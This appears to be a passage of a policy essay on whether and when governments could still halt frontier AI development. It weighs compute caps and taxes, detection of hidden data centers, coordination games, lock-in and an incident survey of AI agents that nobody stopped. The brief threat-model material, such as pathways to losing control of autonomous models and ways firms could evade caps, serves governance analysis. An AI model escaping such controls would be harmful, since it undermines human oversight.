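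### Milder limits

Continuations proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. It argues that this would benefit every AI company, because businesses need years to absorb what current models can do, while the cost of competing keeps rising. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI, so the savings could be large. But the shortage of chips for serving customers is evidence against the claim that AI is far ahead of demand. A cap on construction would worsen that shortage, and companies could still use their existing chips for training.

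felipecalerof opposes such caps because they restrict harmless uses as much as frontier research, including specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The post recommends limiting the compute that each company may spend on research and development in a year. A tax would rise steeply as a company approached the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs would stop it from spending its whole allowance on one giant model. A company could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that it could manage faster progress safely.

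A cap on research compute would affect customers little, because the chips that serve them would be exempt. At Anthropic, it would restrict the larger part of its compute and leave the part that earns money alone. Investors would still lose some of the growth they expected, but gradually. The main difficulty is telling research from other work. A company could evade the cap by labeling its experiments as inference or by dividing itself into several firms. The post suggests checking a company's figures by subtracting the compute used for customers from the total, but this works only if inspectors can verify the customers' share. Caps on each company would also restrict the leaders most and let followers catch up.

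Taxes can slow AI development, but only a cap can reliably halt it. With a cap, governments know how much compute companies will use but not how much the limit will cost them. A tax makes the cost easier to predict, but governments do not know how much research will continue. A company with $146.6 billion available could pay a heavy tax for some time if it thought the next model was worth it.

The post recommends addressing job losses with a separate tax on deployment that rises with a model's capability. The tax would spread the cost of adjustment over time and raise money to help people who had lost work. But customers could avoid it by running openly published models, which limits how high the tax could be. It would also do little to prevent a catastrophe, because one very capable model in limited use may be more dangerous than many weaker ones in wide use.

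The choice between these measures and a full halt depends on whether governments will get a warning. A gradual limit is cheaper, and officials can tighten it as evidence accumulates. felipecalerof accepts that a pause could be better if the harm would come suddenly or without reliable warning. Barnett thinks governments may well get no such warning. Someone who agrees with him has reason to support an early halt on training despite the cost, while someone who expects clear warnings has reason to start with a cap on research and keep most of the economic benefits.

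## Whether feasibility declines gradually or ends at a threshold

A government that begins with mild limits is counting on a warning before it needs a full halt. If the chance of a successful halt shrinks a little every month, officials can follow the decline and decide when to act, but if it collapses in a day, they may find out only afterwards. People who speak of a "point of no return" mostly mean a collapse, but the phrase combines four questions with different answers.

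### Four questions in one phrase

The causes of infeasibility may develop gradually or suddenly. Researchers improve training methods a little at a time, but a company can publish a model's weights in an afternoon. Even if the causes develop gradually, the chance that a halt succeeds may drop suddenly, just as a slowly rising river can flood a town overnight. It also matters whether anyone could undo the change, and whether anyone could recognise it at the time.

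The answers to these questions are largely independent. In June 2026, for example, a US order led Anthropic to shut down two of its models. Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the order covered only foreign nationals, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had cut off every customer by the day after the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The shutdown was abrupt and public, but the general-use model was back worldwide by 1 July, less than three weeks later.

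A theft of model weights would be just as abrupt, but it would be irreversible and might go unnoticed. The spread of AI chips to small buyers is gradual, hard to reverse and only partly visible. Better training methods also arrive gradually. Researchers publish many of them, but no government can make people forget them.

### How hard each change would be to reverse

Barnett focuses on whether governments could undo a change. He lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

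| Reversing it | Pathway | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress | Limits on training |
| Almost impossible | New paradigms, or models that grow more capable by running longer | Limits on training |
| Almost impossible | Development of catastrophically dangerous models | Control of models |
| Almost impossible | Release of catastrophically dangerous models | Control of models |
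| Almost impossible | Release of autonomous models | Control of models |
| Difficult | Inability to track existing chips | Control of hardware |
| Difficult | Inability to track new chip production | Control of hardware |
| Difficult | Distributed training | Limits on training |
| Difficult | Failure of research restrictions | Limits on training |
| Difficult | Society's dependence on AI and support for it | Political will |
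| Difficult | Geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China | Political will |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring | Control of hardware |
| Reversible | Influence of AI companies | Political will |
| Reversible | States' refusal of international verification | Political will |
| Reversible | Lack of deterrence and enforcement | Political will |

The five pathways in the worst category all involve knowledge or files, which people can easily copy and nobody can reliably take back. Three of the four reversible pathways are political, and these are reversible because leaders can change their minds.

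These ratings are one author's judgement, and some are open to argument. Methods for distributed training are published knowledge, just like better algorithms, yet he rates them only difficult to reverse, perhaps because governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters. He also writes that a wide spread of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible", which is stronger than his rating for existing chips. He thinks chips in a few hidden facilities would be easier to deal with if governments had strong political backing.

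He also marks which pathways could directly cause others, and this makes the reversible ones look more dangerous. Eight of the other 14 could lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, including two he calls reversible, the subversion of monitoring and the refusal of verification. A government that refuses foreign inspectors can admit them a year later, but by then somebody may have trained a model that it cannot recall. Weak enforcement could similarly cause research restrictions to fail, which would let algorithms keep improving. Governments therefore have limited time to correct a reversible mistake.

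Barnett doesn't claim to know when a halt would become infeasible. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. He concludes that governments may learn of a threshold only after they have passed it.

### A threshold that looks like a slope

Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can make a sudden change look gradual. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hidden data centers can be reliably detected only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or up to 100,000 if a government is hiding the site.

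Suppose, then, that the smallest site inspectors can find is equally likely, on a logarithmic scale, to lie anywhere between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. On such a scale, 10,000 to 20,000 is as likely as 50,000 to 100,000. Suppose also that the forbidden run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and a third as many each year. After t years it needs N = 100,000 × 3^(−t), and the chance that inspectors could still find the site is

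log₁₀(N / 10,000) = 1 − 0.48t,

until it reaches zero after about 25 months. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a range that starts at 1,000, in case better methods can find smaller sites.

| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Chance of detection, range from 10,000 | Chance of detection, range from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 33,000 | 52% | 76% |
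| 2 | 11,000 | 5% | 52% |
| 3 | 3,700 | 0% | 28% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 0% | 5% |

The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the range or knows how large a dangerous run would be. They show a steady decline of about four percentage points a month in the narrower case. The decline is gradual because officials don't know the true limit, but the calculation assumes that detection fails all at once when that limit is reached. If the limit is 30,000, inspectors can find the site for about 13 months and can't find it afterwards.

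Even if officials somehow knew after a year that they could still find the site, they would have a 91% chance of losing that ability during the following year.

Better evidence would make the gradual decline look more like a threshold again, which would be much more useful to a government than a chance that falls by four percentage points a month. A government could build a disguised cluster of its own and ask its inspectors to find it. If they found one of 20,000 H100-equivalents, and a rival could hide no better, the government could rely on detection for about 18 months, followed by seven or eight months in which it would fail.

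A halt also has to last. Suppose governments want a five-year halt, and their research limits slow algorithmic progress to about 12% a year once the halt starts. If they start now, the chance that the site remains detectable for all five years is about 75%. If they wait a year, the chance is about 28%. If they wait two years, the run will already be so small that the chance is zero. So the delay before a halt can matter more than several years of the halt itself, provided the research limits work.

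### A small change in trust that flips a decision

In politics, by contrast, a gradual cause can have a sudden effect. In the assurance game, a government does best to halt if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to halt too. Suppose its confidence that the rival will halt starts at 60% and falls by two points a year. The government keeps halting for five years, then switches to racing when its confidence reaches 50%. An observer who saw only its behaviour would miss the steady decline that led to the switch.

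Raising confidence by two points would not restore the halt, because once one government races, the other sees this and its own confidence falls far below 50%. Both would then have to regain much more than two points. Carlsmith calls this game a stag hunt and warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If each country assumes that the other will rush, both will rush, and each will think it was right.

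With more than two countries, the order in which they join also matters. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. He imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching one troublemaker.

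He found a similar jump when the thresholds followed a bell curve with the average fixed at 25. As their standard deviation increased, the number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2.

Ten governments might each be willing to halt only after a certain number of others had. If these thresholds ran from 0 to 9, all ten would halt. If an election raised one government's threshold from 1 to 2 beforehand, only one government would halt. The governments' average willingness would be almost the same in both cases, so a lack of joiners is weak evidence that most governments are opposed.

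The comparison has limits, because governments are few and can negotiate. They often write treaties that take effect only after enough countries have ratified them, so that no country has to go first. But this requirement can also keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by 44 named countries, and it has not taken effect because some of them have not ratified it.

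A halt that spreads from one party to the next needs a party with a threshold of zero, meaning one that will halt before anyone else has. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, 2026) examined fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all of them began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This is encouraging for people who want one country or company to start. But a list of established mechanisms probably leaves out many lone rules that nobody copied, and in the past year Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone.

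### The cost of leaving a path

The economic cost of a halt grows as more businesses come to depend on AI, and the economist Brian Arthur's work gives a reason to expect something worse than a gradual increase. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) considers technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Early chance events can give one technology a lead, and the economy becomes "locked in" to it, even if another would have been better. Ordinary taxes and subsidies then do little to change the outcome.

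*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version, sets out the mechanism. Buyers choose between technologies A and B in random order. Some naturally prefer A and others B, but each technology becomes more valuable with every adoption. If A gets far enough ahead, even the buyers who naturally prefer B choose A, and its lead then grows with every purchase.

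Suppose some organisations would gain 10 units more from a set of specialised tools than from general-purpose AI if nobody had adopted either, and that each adoption adds one unit to the value of the chosen option. Once AI is more than 10 adopters ahead, these organisations choose it too. At a lead of 11, a subsidy of two units would be enough to bring them back to the tools, but at a lead of 110 it would take more than 100. Nobody is likely to notice the point at which everyone begins choosing AI, and the subsidy needed to reverse it then grows with each adoption.

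This matters for the deployment tax that some people propose as a milder alternative to a cap. A modest tax might steer businesses towards safer systems while they are still choosing, but achieve very little a few years later. A cap or a ban could still work then, at a higher cost.

Lock-in can be reversed, however. One of Arthur's examples is which side of the road people drive on, where paying individual drivers to switch would be useless. Sweden nevertheless moved from the left to the right in 1967 by ordering everyone to change on the same morning. Arthur also notes that if the gains from adoption level off, both technologies can survive. Nobody knows whether the gains from using general-purpose AI will level off.

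### Why the chance may rise before it falls

Some constraints on a halt may loosen over time, so feasibility may not only decline, as the idea of a closing window assumes. Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically and that AI itself may supply new tools for governing AI. He cites the Second World War as evidence of what governments can do when they are frightened enough. The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money.

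The chance of a successful halt is roughly the chance that governments try multiplied by the chance that they can enforce it. If the chance of enforcement follows the narrower range above (100%, 52% and 5%) and the chance of an attempt rises from 5% now to 30% in a year and 60% in two, the overall chance is 5% now, 16% in a year and 3% in two years. On these invented numbers, the best time for a halt is about a year away, and a year after that the chance is lower than it is now.

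Multiplying the two chances treats them as independent, which makes the combined chance too high in later years. Carlsmith points out that people are less likely to set up a regime if they can foresee that it will fail. Falling enforceability would then limit the will to act, and the combined chance would peak earlier and at a lower level.

The example shows why two well-informed people can disagree about whether a halt is becoming more feasible over time. Someone who looks at chips and algorithms concludes that it is becoming less feasible, while someone who looks at polls and elections concludes the opposite.

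### Which constraint binds first

Much of the disagreement about when a halt becomes infeasible comes from people describing different halts. The table goes through the combinations. In it, a halt on deployment bars companies from running their frontier models, whether for customers or their own staff. "Binds first" means the obstacle governments would hit first if they began arranging the halt today. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

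| Halt | Enforcement | Cost | Politics | Binds first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, one country | Slope: smaller clusters suffice each year | Slope: foreign rivals catch up | Step: a new law or president | Politics |
| Training, United States and China | Slope in the odds, step at any one site | Slope: investment and borrowing grow | Step: trust crosses the level at which halting pays | Politics |
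| Training, whole world | As above, with more places to hide | Slope, steeper for countries that need compensation | Step: a chain of joiners completes or breaks | Politics; enforcement if the halt must last many years |
| Deployment, one country | Step: the weights leave the company | Slope, then lock-in | Step: an order or a court ruling | Cost |
| Deployment, United States and China | Step: somebody trains a model whose absence nobody can prove | Slope, then lock-in | Step, as for training | Enforcement |
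| Deployment, whole world | Step: somebody publishes the weights | Slope, then lock-in | Step, as for training | Enforcement |

Governments have not decided to limit training, and for now that is a bigger obstacle than enforcement. The largest runs still need sites too conspicuous to overlook, and auditors inside the companies could probably enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. An election or a serious accident could change governments' position within months, and few other obstacles could disappear that quickly. If governments became willing to act, the slower decline in their ability to enforce a limit would start to matter. A strict limit, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, would become hard to enforce much sooner than a loose one.

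A global halt on training depends on the same politics in more countries. Over a decade, many more countries could reach the frontier, and finding small hidden sites would then become a harder problem than the politics.

Deployment is different because a finished model needs so few chips to run. Within one country, there is little doubt that the state can control a company that keeps its weights private. The June order took two models offline without a dedicated law, although Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. Losing two models for less than three weeks was bearable, but switching off every frontier model would take away services that a great many businesses now rely on. That disruption would limit a halt before any lack of state power did, and it grows as businesses become more dependent.

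Autonomy may also make a halt harder. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly legal authority for economic and informational harms, and mostly technical means for physical harms and for AI agents, which act on their own. A legislature can grant authority fairly quickly, but it cannot supply the technical means by passing a law. If more of the economy comes to run on agents, the main obstacle to stopping deployment will shift towards a lack of technical means, which is harder to fix.

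The obstacle to a halt between two countries is that nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Leaders who foresaw this would have little reason to sign an agreement, so the failure to reach one would have a technical cause even if it looked political.

A global halt on deploying a model stops being feasible once its weights are public, so feasibility ends at a separate threshold for each model. Governments can no longer stop everyone from running the best openly published models, but they could still do so for models that companies keep on their own servers and models that do not yet exist. There would be a single point of no return only if a released model were so dangerous, by itself or through what people could build with it, that stopping its successors no longer mattered.

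### What follows for acting early

A government that knows only a plausible range for the threshold can still see that waiting reduces the chance of enforcing a halt. In the example above, a one-year delay cuts the chance of enforcing a five-year halt for its full length from about 75% to 28%. This is the best argument for Barnett's advice to act early.

Campaigners can use an unseen threshold to justify any degree of haste, because no evidence can show that it is still far away. They could have demanded an immediate halt in 2023 on these grounds and could do so again in 2030. The threshold might also be in the past, in which case hurrying would achieve nothing.

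Winter and Bullock object to a similar argument, the strict form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any activity that might endanger the public until someone proves it safe. They think it leaves out the harm that regulation can do, and they blame excessive rules on nuclear power for hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. They also think the risk of catastrophe does not settle the matter, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that rules tend to persist once governments adopt them, so acting early to avoid one kind of lock-in can create another.

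These objections are strong against a threshold with no probability attached, but weaker against someone who states a range and accepts what follows from it. That person must accept that a wider range means each month of delay in halting adds less risk of missing the threshold, and that a halt has drawbacks of its own. Carlsmith gives one way to set a limit. Counting both the deaths that safe advanced AI might prevent and other threats to humanity, he estimates that delaying AI by another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from uncontrolled AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years but perhaps not for decades. Under this rule, rushing to halt is justified only while the extra time reduces the risk.

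The two irreversible mistakes are also not equally permanent, because a later government can repeal a bad law, even if that takes decades, but nobody can withdraw published weights. This is a reason for caution about the five pathways in Barnett's worst category, but a much weaker reason to act quickly on the reversible ones. The June withdrawal is a useful comparison, because a short, unnecessary halt does little harm if the government has said how it will end. Few rules specify how a halt will end. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to be able to stop a system, and that none fully explains when it may restart.

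Repeated false alarms could also make later halts harder. Carlsmith warns that poorly judged restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. A government that had halted development twice over false alarms might find a third halt politically impossible.

Many preparations avoid this problem because they do not stop anything. Barnett wants governments to trace existing chips, steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it, keep chip production concentrated and require companies to report their models' capabilities. He says explicitly that these steps are not a halt. Winter and Bullock oppose a moratorium but also want governments to build capacity first. They concede that officials may be too eager to use new powers, and rely on elected bodies to restrain those officials.

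Preparation also makes some thresholds easier to see. Rosenbacke proposes that AI companies publish two clocks, one for the time it takes to build a system and one for the time it takes to check it. If building kept getting faster and checking did not, outsiders would have a warning that didn't depend on a company's opinion of its own models.

But preparation protects against some pathways to infeasibility much better than others. A chip registry and tested monitoring tools would keep governments from losing track of hardware and let them begin a halt sooner after deciding on one. They would not slow algorithmic progress or stop a company from training a dangerous model on chips that governments knew about. Someone who expects the first dangerous model to come years after the monitoring tools are ready can reasonably prepare now and decide later, but someone who expects it within a year or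 two cannot, because the model would already exist when the preparations were finished and the halt would have to control it.
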